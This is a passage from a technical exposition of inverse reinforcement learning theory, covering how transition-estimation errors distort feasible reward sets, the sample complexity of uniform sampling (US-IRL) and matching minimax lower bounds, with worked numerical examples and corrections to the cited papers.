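The 2021 analysis stopped at about this point, but r̃ may have entries outside [−1, 1] and so lie outside the estimated set. In the two-stage example, take r₁(a₁) = r₁(a₂) = 1, V(s₊) = 1 and V(s₋) = −1. When 0.5 replaces 0.6, r̃₁(a₁) comes to 1 + 0.1·2 = 1.2. Metelli and colleagues repair this by dividing the whole reward by 1 + e. No entry of r̃ is larger than 1 + e in size, so the result r̂ fits within the limits, and scaling a reward down does not change which policies are optimal. The distance from r to r̂ is then

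|r − r̃/(1 + e)| = |(r − r̃) + e·r| / (1 + e) ≤ (e + e) / (1 + e) = 2e / (1 + e).

One e comes from the change in the transition probabilities and the other from the rescaling. The expression 2e/(1 + e) grows with e, so replacing e with ρ gives the stated bound. This bounds the missing error, and the same argument with the two problems swapped bounds the spurious error.

In the example, the L1 error is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and two stages remain, so ρ = 0.4. The bound is 0.8/1.4 = 4/7, or about 0.57, which is four times the exact distance of 1/7. Part of the slack comes from counting two remaining stages when only the later one contributes to the next state's value. Using e = 0.2 instead would lower the bound to 1/3. The rest comes from the proof keeping all the values and penalties fixed, when a closer reward can usually be found by changing them. The reward with r̃₁(a₁) = 1.2 was built from one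 that already satisfied the estimated condition and needed no change.

The theorem is informative only when ρ is below 1. This requires the learner to know exactly which actions the expert plays and to have an L1 error below 1/H at the first stage. With a horizon of 100, the error must be below 0.01 for every state and action.

### Restrictions that break the connection

People often consider only a restricted set of rewards. Metelli and colleagues show that three common restrictions destroy the continuity, so that an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can move the restricted set by a fixed amount.

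Suppose rewards depend only on the state, a₁ leads to s₊ with probability 1/2 + η/4, and a₂ does so with probability 1/2, while the learner estimates the probability for a₁ as 1/2 − η/4. The L1 error is η. The immediate rewards cancel, so the true condition is r₂(s₊) ≥ r₂(s₋) and the estimated condition is r̂₂(s₊) ≤ r̂₂(s₋). (The estimated inequality is reversed in the main text of the paper, which would make the two sets identical, but the appendix gives the correct direction.) The reward with 1 in s₊ and −1 in s₋ is feasible, and the nearest reward that meets the estimated condition has 0 in both, so the distance is at least 1, however small η is.

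Without the restriction, a slightly higher immediate reward for a₁ would make up for the error. The restriction rules this out, so only the sign of the difference between the two actions matters. If the learner gets the sign right, the state-only set can be more accurate than the unrestricted one. For example, estimating a₁'s probability as 0.5 instead of 0.6 causes no error when a₂'s is 0.4. But if a₁ and a₂ actually have the same effect, every state-only reward makes the expert's first choice optimal, and even a tiny estimated difference between them wrongly excludes half of these rewards. More data makes the estimated difference smaller but rarely exactly zero.

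**Rewards that are the same at every stage.** In this example the agent starts in s₀ and may move to s₁, which it cannot leave. The expert plays a₂ at the first stage and a₁ at the second. Action a₂ keeps the agent in s₀ with probability 1/2 + η/4, and a₁ does so with probability 1/2. The expert's second choice implies that a₁ pays at least as much as a₂ in s₀. The first choice can then be optimal only if a₂'s better chance of staying makes up for its lower pay:

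0 ≤ r(s₀, a₁) − r(s₀, a₂) ≤ (η/4)·(r(s₀, a₁) − r(s₁)).

It follows that r(s₀, a₁) is at least r(s₁). If the learner estimates 1/2 − η/4 for a₂, it concludes that r(s₀, a₁) is at most r(s₁). The reward with r(s₀, a₁) = 1, r(s₀, a₂) = 1 − η/12 and r(s₁) = 1/2 is feasible, but the smallest change to the entries 1 and 1/2 that satisfies the estimated condition moves both to 3/4, so the distance is at least 1/4. (The paper's description of the example swaps the two actions, and its main text has η/6 in place of η/12, which would make the reward infeasible.) Setting both rewards in s₀ to 1 and the reward in s₁ to −1 raises the distance to 1.

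**Rewards with a fixed margin.** Here every action that the expert doesn't play must be worse by at least a given amount. In the original two-stage example, the largest possible advantage of a₁ over a₂ at the start is 2 + 0.2·2 = 2.4. If the learner estimates 0.6 as 0.5, this falls to 2.2 in the estimated problem. With a required margin of 2.3 at that stage, the true set contains rewards but the estimated set is empty. With a margin of exactly 2.4, any estimate between 0.2 and 0.6 empties the set, however close to 0.6 it is. The paper's own example is wrong as printed, because its estimated set isn't empty. The definition there allows ties, so the set includes the zero reward, and even without ties, exchanging the rewards of s₊ and s₋ restores the margin. The conclusion is still correct if the learner estimates that the two actions have the same effect.

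Metelli and colleagues argue that when continuity fails, a learner cannot recover the restricted set efficiently by estimating the transition probabilities. They add that this limitation comes from how the problem is posed and does not mean that state-only rewards are unlearnable in general.

### Close sets can contain distant rewards

A small Hausdorff distance guarantees that every estimated reward is close to some feasible reward, which may not be the expert's. Two rewards in the same feasible set can differ by as much as 2 in a single entry, and improving the estimate does not reduce this difference.

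The consequences can be serious even in the environment where the learner observed the expert. If the learner estimates the 0.6 as 0.5, as before, it may pick the reward with r₁(a₁) = 1, r₁(a₂) = 0.79, V(s₊) = −1 and V(s₋) = 1. In the estimated problem, a₁ is better by 0.01. In the real environment, a₂ is better by 0.19, so an agent that optimises this reward there will play a₂. If the expert's actual reward is 1 for a₁, −1 for a₂, 1 in s₊ and −1 in s₋, the agent loses 2.4, the largest loss possible from the first choice. For any error in estimating the 0.6, however small, the estimated set contains a reward that leads to the same choice and the same loss.

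This is consistent with the conversion factor of 2H, which limits the loss under the nearest feasible reward. Here, the two actions are almost equally good under that reward. A rule that avoids near-ties might also avoid the loss, but this does not follow from the guarantee on the set. In 2023, Metelli and colleagues left open how their guarantee relates to the accuracy of a single reward chosen by a rule such as maximum margin or maximum entropy.

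A change of environment can cause a loss even when the learner knows the feasible set exactly, as in the robot example when the left route deteriorated. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a large class of assumptions about how experts choose their actions, a learned reward that fits the behaviour perfectly can have different optimal policies from the true reward once the transition probabilities change. It also proves a similar result for changes in the discount factor.

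Removing this ambiguity requires different evidence or stronger assumptions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both. Its algorithm chooses, within a budget, the transition dynamics under which the expert gives demonstrations, and it assumes that the reward is linear in features. The aim is to find a single reward that transfers across a family of dynamics, which no bound on the Hausdorff distance provides.

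## How many samples are enough: uniform sampling

If the learner knows the expert's policy, only errors in the transition probabilities can distort the feasible set, and the Lipschitz theorem bounds the distortion. The next step is to work out how many samples make those errors small enough.

Uniform Sampling IRL (US-IRL) estimates the feasible reward set in the simplest way, by querying a generative model equally often everywhere. Metelli and colleagues studied this sampling scheme under a weaker criterion in 2021 and under the Hausdorff distance between whole reward sets in 2023.

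### The algorithm

The learner fixes ε and δ and then repeats the following round.

1. For every state s, action a and stage h, ask the generative model for one next state. A round therefore costs SAH samples.
2. Update the estimates: p̂ₕ(s′ | s, a) is the fraction of the samples drawn so far for (s, a, h) that led to s′.
3. Compute a confidence width for every triple (s, a, h). If n is the number of samples per triple so far, the width is

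   Cₕ(s, a) = 2(H − h + 1)·√(2β(n, δ)/n),

   where β(n, δ) = log(SAH/δ) + (S − 1)·log(2.718…·(1 + n/(S − 1))).
4. Stop if every width is at most ε. Otherwise, start another round.

The output is the set of rewards that satisfy the feasibility inequalities with p̂ in place of p.

All triples have the same n, so the first stage always has the largest width and determines when the algorithm stops. The width also doesn't depend on which next states were sampled. One can therefore calculate the number of rounds before drawing any samples.

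### Where the width comes from

The width is the result of three inequalities. The first is the Lipschitz theorem, which for a known policy gives

Hausdorff distance ≤ 2·max (H − h + 1)·(L1 transition error).

The second is Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the L1 error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ:

L1 error ≤ √(2·KL(p̂, p)), where KL(p̂, p) = Σ p̂(s′)·log(p̂(s′)/p(s′)).

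Pinsker's inequality gives a bound only slightly larger than the L1 error when the distributions are close. In the two-stage example, where the learner estimated a probability of 0.6 as 0.5, the L1 error is 0.2 and the bound is 0.202.

The third inequality limits the KL divergence itself. *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020) proves that for a distribution over S outcomes, with probability at least 1 − δ,

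n·KL(p̂, p) ≤ log(1/δ) + (S − 1)·log(2.718…·(1 + n/(S − 1)))

for every sample size n simultaneously. There are SAH distributions to estimate, so US-IRL allows each a failure probability of δ/(SAH). That keeps the total at δ and turns log(1/δ) into log(SAH/δ), which gives β. Putting the three inequalities together gives

Hausdorff distance ≤ 2·max (H − h + 1)·√(2β(n, δ)/n),

which is the largest width. When the algorithm stops, this is at most ε.

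The main text of the 2023 paper has an extra factor of √2 in the interval width, but the proof in its appendix agrees with the derivation above. The wider interval would still be valid but would roughly double the number of samples needed.

### Counting the samples

At the first stage, the width is at most ε when

n ≥ 8H²·β(n, δ)/ε².

The right-hand side also contains n, but only inside a logarithm, so the inequality has a solution. Multiplying by the number of triples, SAH, gives the sample complexity

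Õ(H³SA·(log(1/δ) + S)/ε²).

The number of triples contributes one factor each of S, A and H. The other two factors of H arise because the value of the next state can be nearly as large as H, so an error in the transition probabilities can cause an error H times as large in the reward. Reducing an error by a factor of H takes H² times as many samples, and the same inverse-square relationship between error and sample size gives the factor 1/ε². The sum log(1/δ) + S comes from β, where the logarithm comes from the required confidence and S from the number of unknown probabilities in each distribution.

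Suppose S = 10, A = 4, H = 12, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Then 8H²/ε² is 115,200, and the inequality holds once n reaches about 1.73 × 10⁷. There are 480 triples, so US-IRL draws a total of about 8.3 × 10⁹ samples. With these samples, the L1 error in every distribution at the first stage is at most 0.1/24, or about 0.004.

At that point β is about 150, of which only 10.8 comes from log(SAH/δ). Lowering δ from 0.01 to 10⁻⁶ therefore raises the number of samples by about 6.5%, while halving ε raises it by a factor of 4.35.

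The theorem in the published version of the 2023 paper gives an explicit limit, which comes to 1.5 × 10¹⁰ samples here. The preprint's smaller logarithmic factor would give 7.3 × 10⁹, but this can't be right, because the stopping rule requires 8.3 × 10⁹.

Sampling every stage equally often is somewhat wasteful, since errors at late stages matter less. If the learner stopped sampling each triple as soon as that triple's width reached ε, the total in the example would fall to a little over a third of its current value. The saving approaches two thirds for long horizons, so stopping early changes the constant but not the rate.

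A larger saving is possible if the transition probabilities are the same at every stage. The learner can then pool its samples across stages, so it has only SA distributions to estimate instead of SAH. The bound becomes

Õ(H²SA·(log(1/δ) + S)/ε²),

and the total in the example falls to about 6.8 × 10⁸. The rewards and the expert's policy may still vary from stage to stage.

### Why the number of states counts twice

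The bound grows with S² because S appears both in the number of triples and in β. The factor of S from β would disappear if the learner needed to be accurate for only one value function V, chosen before sampling. It would then only have to estimate the expected value Σ p(s′)V(s′) for each triple, and by Hoeffding's inequality, the number of samples needed per triple does not depend on S.

The Hausdorff distance also accounts for the value function that makes the effect of the estimation errors largest. For values between −H and H, the resulting error is H times the L1 error, so the learner has to estimate the whole probability vector.

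The L1 error is twice the largest amount by which p̂ overestimates the probability of any group of states. There are 2^S − 2 such groups, leaving out the empty group and the group of all states. By Hoeffding's inequality, the overestimate for a single group exceeds t with probability at most exp(−2nt²). A union bound over all the groups divides the allowed failure probability δ by about 2^S, which adds log 2^S, or about 0.69·S, to log(1/δ).

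This argument also gives a complete guarantee for uniform sampling if the learner fixes the number of rounds in advance:

n ≥ 8H²·(log(SAH/δ) + S·log 2)/ε².

It has the same form as the condition for US-IRL, except that S is not multiplied by the logarithm of n. The table compares the number of samples per triple for A = 4, H = 12, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01.

| S | One value function chosen in advance | All value functions, fixed number of rounds | US-IRL's stopping rule |
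|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 million | 2.0 million | 17 million |
| 100 | 1.6 million | 9.5 million | 177 million |
| 1,000 | 1.9 million | 82 million | 1.8 billion |

Covering all value functions takes only about 1.5 times as many samples as covering one when there are 10 states, but 44 times as many when there are 1,000. The remaining difference, between the last two columns, comes from using an inequality that holds at every sample size simultaneously. An algorithm that uses its data to decide when to stop needs such an inequality, but US-IRL doesn't need one. With the fixed number of rounds, the total in the example would be about 9.8 × 10⁸ samples instead of 8.3 × 10⁹.

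Metelli and colleagues chose the KL inequality because a naive use of an L1 inequality gives the product S·log(1/δ), whereas β contains a sum. The argument over groups of states also gives a sum, so both approaches lead to the same rate up to logarithmic factors.

The same S appears in reward-free exploration, where the learner explores an environment so that it can later compute a good policy for any reward. There too, the learner doesn't know while sampling which value function will matter. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) uses almost the same β, with 2SAH in place of SAH.

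### Earlier bounds

The bounds from 2021 and 2022 have no second factor of S because they use the weaker criterion, which compares a reference pair of rewards instead of all rewards at once. They also use a different measure of error.

| Result | What it measures | Access | Sample complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues, 2021 | Optimal Q-values, reference pair | Generative model | Õ(γ²SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²)) |
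| *Active Exploration*, uniform sampling | Value lost from the start, reference pair | Generative model | Õ(H⁵SA/ε²) |
| *Active Exploration*, AceIRL | Value lost from the start, reference pair | Whole episodes | Õ(H⁵SA/ε²) |
| Metelli and colleagues, 2023 | Largest entrywise gap, all rewards | Generative model | Õ(H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε²) |

The 2021 result is for tasks without a final stage, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. Here 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon H, so the bound corresponds to H⁴SA/ε².

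Most of the difference between the H⁵ in the 2022 bounds and the H³ of 2023 comes from the unit of error. Uniform sampling in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a confidence width that shrinks like H/√n, much as in US-IRL, but it stops only when H times the width is below ε, because errors in the reward's entries can add up over H stages. This requires H² times as many samples. A guarantee on the loss would increase US-IRL's sample requirement in the same way. The conversion factor is 2H, so US-IRL would run with ε/(2H) in place of ε, and its bound would become H⁵SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε². In the same unit, the two bounds therefore have the same power of H, and the additional S comes from covering all rewards.

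The 2022 bounds have a further factor of H that the 2021 bound lacks. *Active Exploration* attributes it to rewards that may change from stage to stage. This can't be the whole explanation, since the 2023 bound for pooled samples allows such rewards without the extra factor. In the 2022 paper, the transition probabilities are the same at every stage, so the estimator pools samples across stages. However, the confidence width counts only the samples from a single stage.

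The proof in *Active Exploration* misses the second factor of S because one of its lemmas uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound Σ |(p(s′) − p̂(s′))·V(s′)|, with the absolute value inside the sum. Hoeffding's inequality bounds only the absolute value of the whole sum. If V is constant, the lemma's sum is proportional to the L1 error, which grows with the number of states. The lemma therefore does not extend the guarantee beyond a fixed reference reward.

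AceIRL, the main algorithm of that paper, doesn't need a generative model and matches the worst-case rate of uniform sampling. A second form of its bound is smaller when the expert's actions are clearly better than the others under the relevant reward. The more recent active learning algorithm in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still begins with a uniform phase. It cycles through the available transition dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward, and only then selects dynamics to reduce the remaining uncertainty. Its guaranteed rate doesn't depend on how many dynamics are available.

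In simulations, uniform sampling needs far fewer samples than any of these bounds suggest. *Active Exploration* measured how many samples it took to find a policy whose loss was below 40% of the gap between the best and worst policies. The averages were about 1,900 and 1,980 on two test environments made of chains of states. This target is much looser than a Hausdorff distance of 0.1 and concerns a single selected reward, so the results don't contradict the theory. They suggest that someone who only wants a reasonable policy won't need billions of samples.

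### When the learner does not know the expert's policy

When the expert's policy is unknown, each query also returns an expert action, so each round of US-IRL yields A expert actions for every state and stage. If the expert is deterministic, one round is therefore enough to determine the policy.

If the expert randomises, the learner may miss an action that the expert plays rarely. Metelli and colleagues therefore assume that any action the expert plays has probability at least π_min, which is known.

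The chance of missing such an action in m observations is at most (1 − π_min)^m. This is no more than δ when

m ≥ log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − π_min)).

For small π_min, the right-hand side is approximately log(1/δ)/π_min.

To cover all states, actions, stages and sample sizes, US-IRL replaces log(1/δ) here with log(4SAHm²/δ). It adds 2(H − h + 1) to the width of a triple until the number of expert actions observed in that state and stage meets this condition. The added term is at least 2, so the algorithm can't stop before then. (The paper prints the condition the wrong way round, so that the term would appear once there was enough data and the algorithm would never stop. The proof uses the correct version.) The other half of the allowed failure probability goes to the transitions, and the sample complexity becomes

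Õ(H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² + SH·log(1/δ)/log(1/(1 − π_min))),

plus SH samples to observe the expert at least once everywhere.

The new term doesn't contain ε because more observations make a missed action less likely but don't reduce the error it causes. A missed action can put the estimated set at the maximum distance of 1 from the true one, however accurate everything else is. An error in a transition probability, by contrast, shrinks gradually as data accumulate.

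In the example with 10 states and 12 stages, a minimum probability π_min of 0.01 requires about 2,800 observations of the expert in each state and stage, and a minimum of 0.001 requires about 33,000. By the time US-IRL has estimated the transitions, it has observed the expert about 69 million times in each state and stage, so the unknown policy would prolong the run only if π_min were below about 7 in 10 million. The bound adds the two sample requirements, but the larger one determines when the algorithm stops, because every query returns both a next state and an expert action. If the learner already knows the transition probabilities, estimating the policy can still account for most of the samples needed.

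No algorithm can do much better on the policy term. Suppose the learner knows all the transition probabilities, and two experts differ only in one state at one stage. There, the first expert always plays a₀, while the second plays a₁ with probability π_min and a₀ otherwise. Both actions lead to the same next state. A reward of 1 for a₀ and −1 for a₁ is feasible for the first expert, but the second expert's behaviour is optimal only if the two rewards are equal. The nearest such reward gives 0 to both actions, so the two feasible sets are at least 1 apart, and no estimate can be less than 1/2 away from both.

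After m observations in that state and stage, the second expert has played only a₀ with probability (1 − π_min)^m, and the data are then exactly what the first expert would have produced. An algorithm that is correct for the first expert with probability at least 1 − δ must be wrong for the second with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − π_min)^m. To keep this below δ, it needs

m ≥ log((1 − δ)/δ)/log(1/(1 − π_min)).

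The rare action could be in any state and at any stage, so the learner must make this many observations in each. Metelli and colleagues carry out the argument for algorithms that choose their queries adaptively and obtain a lower bound of

SH·log(1/δ)/(8·log(1/(1 − π_min))),

for ε up to 1/2 and δ below 1/16. This matches the policy term in the upper bound up to constants and logarithmic factors.

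As π_min tends to zero, both bounds tend to infinity. Without a positive minimum, no algorithm can meet the PAC requirement, because for any number of observations there is an expert with an action too rare to show up in them. The learner also can't check the assumption from its data, because an expert who plays some action once in a billion times looks the same in any realistic sample as one who never plays it.

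This impossibility concerns only spurious rewards, because overlooking an action never excludes a true reward. A learner that only has to avoid missing true rewards therefore needs no minimum probability, and the bound for a known policy applies unchanged.

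## How many samples are necessary: the lower bound

US-IRL draws billions of samples on a problem with only ten states, which raises the question of whether a cleverer algorithm could manage with far fewer. In 2023, Metelli and colleagues proved that on the hardest problems no algorithm can improve on its rate by more than logarithmic factors. For every (ε, δ)-PAC algorithm there is an IRL problem on which the expected number of samples is at least

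Ω(H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε²).

The theorem requires ε ≤ 1/64, δ ≤ 1/32, S ≥ 9, A ≥ 2 and H ≥ 12. If the transition probabilities are the same at every stage, H² replaces H³. US-IRL matches both rates up to logarithmic factors, so it is minimax optimal up to those factors.

The error is the Hausdorff distance based on the largest entrywise gap, and the samples come from a generative model. The learner already knows the expert's policy, so the bound counts only the samples needed to learn the transitions; querying the expert in every state would add to that. The algorithm may choose each query based on earlier answers, and the bound holds however it turns the data into a set of rewards. Directing samples to informative states can therefore help on easier problems or save a constant factor, but it can't improve the worst-case rate.

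The term log(1/δ) exceeds S only if the failure probability δ is below e^(−S), which is about 1 in 22,000 for ten states and less than 10⁻⁴³ for 100 states. In all but the smallest problems, the number of samples required therefore grows with S². In ordinary reinforcement learning it grows only with S, so estimating the whole feasible set is harder in this respect, as is reward-free exploration.

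### From estimating a set to telling problems apart

The proof uses the standard method of constructing problems that are hard to tell apart. If two IRL problems have feasible sets more than 2ε apart, an estimate within ε of the true set is closer to that set than to the other, so it identifies the learner's problem.

The KL divergence measures how different the data from the two problems are. Suppose the problems differ only in what one action does in one state at one stage. Then only samples of that action in that state and stage help tell the problems apart. The divergence between all the data from one problem and all the data from the other is the expected number of these samples multiplied by the divergence of a single sample. This holds even if the learner chooses its queries adaptively.

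To prove a strong bound, one therefore looks for problems whose transition probabilities are as close as possible but whose feasible sets are slightly more than 2ε apart, so that no set is within ε of two of them. Metelli and colleagues use two families of problems, one for each term in the sum.

### A hidden action

Each problem in the family that gives log(1/δ) has two absorbing states, s₊ and s₋. In the base problem, every action in each of S − 4 ordinary states leads to s₊ or s₋ with probability 1/2 each. The expert always plays a₀. Each alternative problem changes a single action a\* other than a₀, in one ordinary state s at one stage h, so that it leads to s₊ with probability 1/2 + ε′. The two remaining states send the agent to a random ordinary state after a random wait, so that a similar construction works for learners that can only run whole episodes.

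Let G₊ and G₋ be the total rewards that the agent collects after stage h if it lands in s₊ or s₋. Each is between −(H − h) and H − h. In the base problem, a₀ and a\* have the same consequences, so a₀ is at least as good as a\* when

r(a₀) ≥ r(a\*).

In the alternative problem, the condition is

r(a₀) + ½G₊ + ½G₋ ≥ r(a\*) + (½ + ε′)G₊ + (½ − ε′)G₋,

which simplifies to

r(a₀) ≥ r(a\*) + ε′(G₊ − G₋).

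If the reward is −1 per stage in s₊ and 1 per stage in s₋, then G₊ − G₋ = −2(H − h), so a\* has a disadvantage of 2ε′(H − h) in the alternative problem. If we also set r(a\*) = 1 and r(a₀) = 1 − 2ε′(H − h), the higher immediate reward for a\* exactly offsets this disadvantage, so the expert's choice of a₀ is optimal, tied with a\*.

In the base problem, a\* has no disadvantage to offset, so a₀ falls short by 2ε′(H − h). Changing the rewards in s₊ and s₋ doesn't help, because they don't appear in the base condition. The cheapest repair lowers r(a\*) and raises r(a₀) by half the shortfall each. The two feasible sets are therefore at least

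ε′(H − h)

apart. (The preprint swaps the names of the two actions in this step, which reverses the constraint in the minimisation. The published version has them the right way round, and the distance is the same.)

For this distance to be at least 2ε, ε′ must be at least 2ε/(H − h). In the proof, the hidden action can appear at H/2 different stages, from stage 3 to stage H/2 + 2, and ε′ = 2ε/(H/2 − 2) for all of them. With H = 12 and ε = 0.1, ε′ is 0.05, so the learner has to distinguish a probability of 0.55 from one of 0.5.

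The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits how well any test can do this. For two distributions P and Q and any event E,

P(E) + Q(not E) ≥ ½·exp(−KL(P, Q)).

Let P describe the learner's data in the base problem and Q its data in the alternative, and let E be the event that the learner's estimate is nearer to the alternative's feasible set. Both terms on the left are then probabilities of a wrong answer. A PAC algorithm keeps each at or below δ, so the divergence must be at least log(1/(4δ)). One sample of a\* contributes at most 8ε′² to it. In the base problem, the expected number of samples from this state, action and stage is therefore at least

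log(1/(4δ))/(8ε′²) = (H/2 − 2)²·log(1/(4δ))/(32ε²).

For H = 12, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this is about 161.

The hidden action could be any of A − 1 actions, in any of S − 4 states, at any of H/2 stages. All these alternatives share one base problem, so a learner facing the base problem has to collect the required samples everywhere, even though there is no hidden action to find. Summing over all the places gives

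(S − 4)(A − 1)(H/2)(H/2 − 2)²·log(1/(4δ))/(32ε²),

which is of order H³SA·log(1/δ)/ε².

One factor of H comes from the number of stages at which the action's transition probabilities could be altered. The other two arise because the agent stays in the absorbing state for up to H stages, so a change in probability of order ε/H is enough to change a reward entry by ε. Detecting a change that small takes on the order of H²/ε² samples. If the transition probabilities are the same at every stage, the alteration is present at every stage and the learner can pool its samples across stages, which removes the first factor and leaves H².

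### An action with exponentially many possible effects

In the hidden-action problems, a learner only has to decide whether a given action is normal. To obtain the extra factor of S, Metelli and colleagues gave each action so many possible effects that finding the right one takes a number of samples proportional to S.

Each ordinary state now leads to m absorbing states, where m is about S/2. The expert's action a₀ leads to each of them with probability 1/m. Any other action a leads to absorbing state k with probability

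(1 + ε′vₖ)/m,

where half of the signs vₖ are +1 and half are −1. The vector v = (v₁, …, vₘ) can be different for every state, action and stage, and the learner doesn't know it. With Gₖ for the total reward collected in absorbing state k, the expert's choice is optimal when

r(a₀) ≥ r(a) + (ε′/m)·Σ vₖGₖ.

Suppose the reward in state k is −vₖ per stage. If the true vector is v, action a leads more often to exactly those states with reward −1, which lowers its later reward by a total of ε′(H − h). With r(a) = 1 and r(a₀) = 1 − ε′(H − h), the two actions tie and the reward is feasible. If the true vector is instead w, which differs from v in D positions, the reduction for a is only ε′(H − h)(1 − 2D/m), so a₀ is worse than a by 2ε′(H − h)·D/m.

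Suppose there are four absorbing states, four stages remain and ε′ = 0.1. If v = (+1, +1, −1, −1), the reward in the four states is −1, −1, 1 and 1 per stage, with r(a) = 1 and r(a₀) = 0.6. Playing a lowers the expected later reward by 0.4, so both actions have value 0.6. If v is actually (+1, −1, +1, −1) but the reward is the same, a leads more often to one state with reward −1 and one with reward 1, and these effects cancel. Action a then has value 1, while a₀ still has value 0.6.

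The smallest change that removes the shortfall lowers r(a), raises r(a₀), and adjusts the rewards in the absorbing states where the two vectors differ. In the example, changing all these entries by t reduces the shortfall of 0.4 by 2.2t, so t is 0.4/2.2, or about 0.18. In general, with u = ε′(H − h)·D/m, the distance between the feasible sets is at least 2u/(2 + u). Metelli and colleagues use the simpler bound u/2.

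Two vectors thus give feasible sets that are far apart if they differ in a fixed share of their positions. The proof requires a large collection of vectors in which every pair differs in at least m/16 positions. We can build it by choosing vectors one at a time and, after each choice, discarding every vector that differs from the chosen one in fewer than m/16 positions. The first m/2 signs can be chosen freely, since the other half can always balance them, which gives 2^(m/2) possibilities. Each choice rules out at most (8e)^(m/16) of these, or about 2^(0.28m). The collection therefore has at least 2^(0.22m) vectors. This is more than 2^(m/5), which is over a million when m = 100.

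Comparing these vectors in pairs would again give only log(1/δ). The proof instead uses Fano's inequality, which applies to many possibilities at once. If M problems are equally likely, any test gives the wrong answer with probability at least

1 − (K + log 2)/log M,

where K is the average KL divergence between the data from each problem and the data from a common reference problem. In the reference problem here, a leads to all m states equally often. One sample of a then contributes at most 2ε′² to K. Since a PAC algorithm errs with probability at most δ, the number of samples from this state, action and stage, averaged over the vectors, is at least

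((1 − δ)·log M − log 2)/(2ε′²).

Because M is at least 2^(m/5), log M is proportional to m and therefore to S. Identifying the vector takes at least m/5 bits of information, and each sample supplies only on the order of ε′² bits. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) remarks that a similar lower bound derived from Pinsker's inequality generally loses a factor of log M. In this proof, that would remove the factor of S that Metelli and colleagues wanted.

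The separation again requires ε′ to be proportional to ε/H, so each state, action and stage needs on the order of SH²/ε² samples. Summing these numbers takes one more step than before, because they are averages over many problems, not expectations in a single base problem. If the vector for every state, action and stage is chosen independently at random, the total is of order H³S²A/ε² on average, so at least one problem requires at least that many samples.

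Any algorithm must satisfy both bounds, so it needs at least as many samples as the larger one, which is at least half their sum. This proves the theorem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* adapts both constructions to tasks with a discount factor γ and no final stage. For the part that grows with S², it obtains S²A/((1 − γ)²ε²), which is the rate for pooled samples with 1/(1 − γ) in place of H.

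### Conditions and constants

The appendix of the 2023 paper proves the S² part of the lower bound only for S ≥ 16 and H ≥ 131, while the main theorem states S ≥ 9 and H ≥ 12. The published version still has this mismatch. The construction actually needs at least 34 states, because it uses 2m + 2 states and assumes that m is divisible by 16.

Neither gap changes the rate much. Since δ is at most 1/32, log(1/δ) is at least 3.4, so S is less than ten times log(1/δ) when there are fewer than 34 states. The hidden-action bound alone then gives the whole sum up to a constant factor. The condition H ≥ 131 is left over from the preprint, which allowed ε up to 1 and needed a long horizon to keep ε′ below 1/2. For ε up to 1/72, the same construction works for any horizon of at least 12.

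The constants are less reliable. The preprint states the bound as

(H³SA/(1024ε²))·(½·log(1/δ) + S/5),

and the main theorem of the published version drops the numbers. The appendix still gives 1/5120 as the constant for the S² part, but for large S, A and H the last lines of its proof yield only about 1/2,600,000.

The two bounds can be far apart even when their rates match, as in the example from the analysis of US-IRL, where S = 10, A = 4, H = 12, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Only the hidden-action construction applies in this example because ε is above 1/64.

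| Bound | Samples |
|---|---|
| Lower bound, with the preprint's constant of 1/2048 | 1.6 × 10⁴ |
| Lower bound, from the exact sum in the proof | 1.7 × 10⁴ |
| Lower bound, with tighter steps | 4.9 × 10⁵ |
| Upper bound, with a fixed number of rounds | 9.8 × 10⁸ |
| Upper bound, with US-IRL's stopping rule | 8.3 × 10⁹ |

US-IRL draws almost half a million times as many samples as the published proof shows to be necessary. Much of this gap comes from looseness in the arguments. For the third row, one can replace the upper bound of 8ε′² on the divergence of a sample with its exact value, which is only about 2ε′². One can also choose a different ε′ for each stage, so that the feasible sets are always exactly 2ε apart. Finally, a learner with a generative model doesn't need the two states that take the agent to the ordinary ones, so the hidden action can be in any of eight states and at any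 stage except the last.

That leaves a factor of about 2,000 between the third and fourth rows. Part of it comes from how the two bounds convert errors in probabilities into distances between sets. For the same transition error, the Lipschitz theorem allows a distance four times as large as in the hidden-action problems. The lower bound also requires sets that are 2ε apart, while the upper bound is for an error of ε. Together these differences make a factor of eight in accuracy, or 64 in samples. Most of the rest arises because uniform sampling treats late stages like the first one, and because the upper bound allows for errors at every state, action and stage and for all value functions at once. The theory therefore predicts well how the requirement changes if the horizon doubles, but it leaves the number of samples uncertain by a factor in the thousands.

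### An earlier bound for a single reward

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already obtained a lower bound of order S log S by applying Fano's inequality to a family of IRL problems. Their learner only has to find one reward that makes the expert's policy the unique optimum.

Their problems have two actions, a discount factor and rewards that depend only on the state. The expert's action leads to every state with equal probability, and the other action's transition probabilities differ from problem to problem. In each problem, the rewards that make the expert optimal form a cone. The construction spreads points over a high-dimensional sphere and uses neighbouring points to define cones that don't overlap. The reward at the centre of each cone makes the expert optimal only in that cone's problem. A learner that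 can't tell the problems apart will often return a reward from the wrong cone.

This bound defines error differently from the 2023 bound. It has no tolerance ε, because a reward either makes the expert optimal or it doesn't. A margin β replaces ε. It is the least amount by which the expert's action must be better than the alternative under some suitably scaled reward. The margin also excludes the zero reward.

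For the same task, Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had given an algorithm with an upper bound of order S² log(SA), which is roughly a factor of S above their lower bound. The 2023 theorem also contains S², but it doesn't close that gap, because a learner could find one suitable reward without knowing the whole feasible set accurately.

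### Other distances and easier problems

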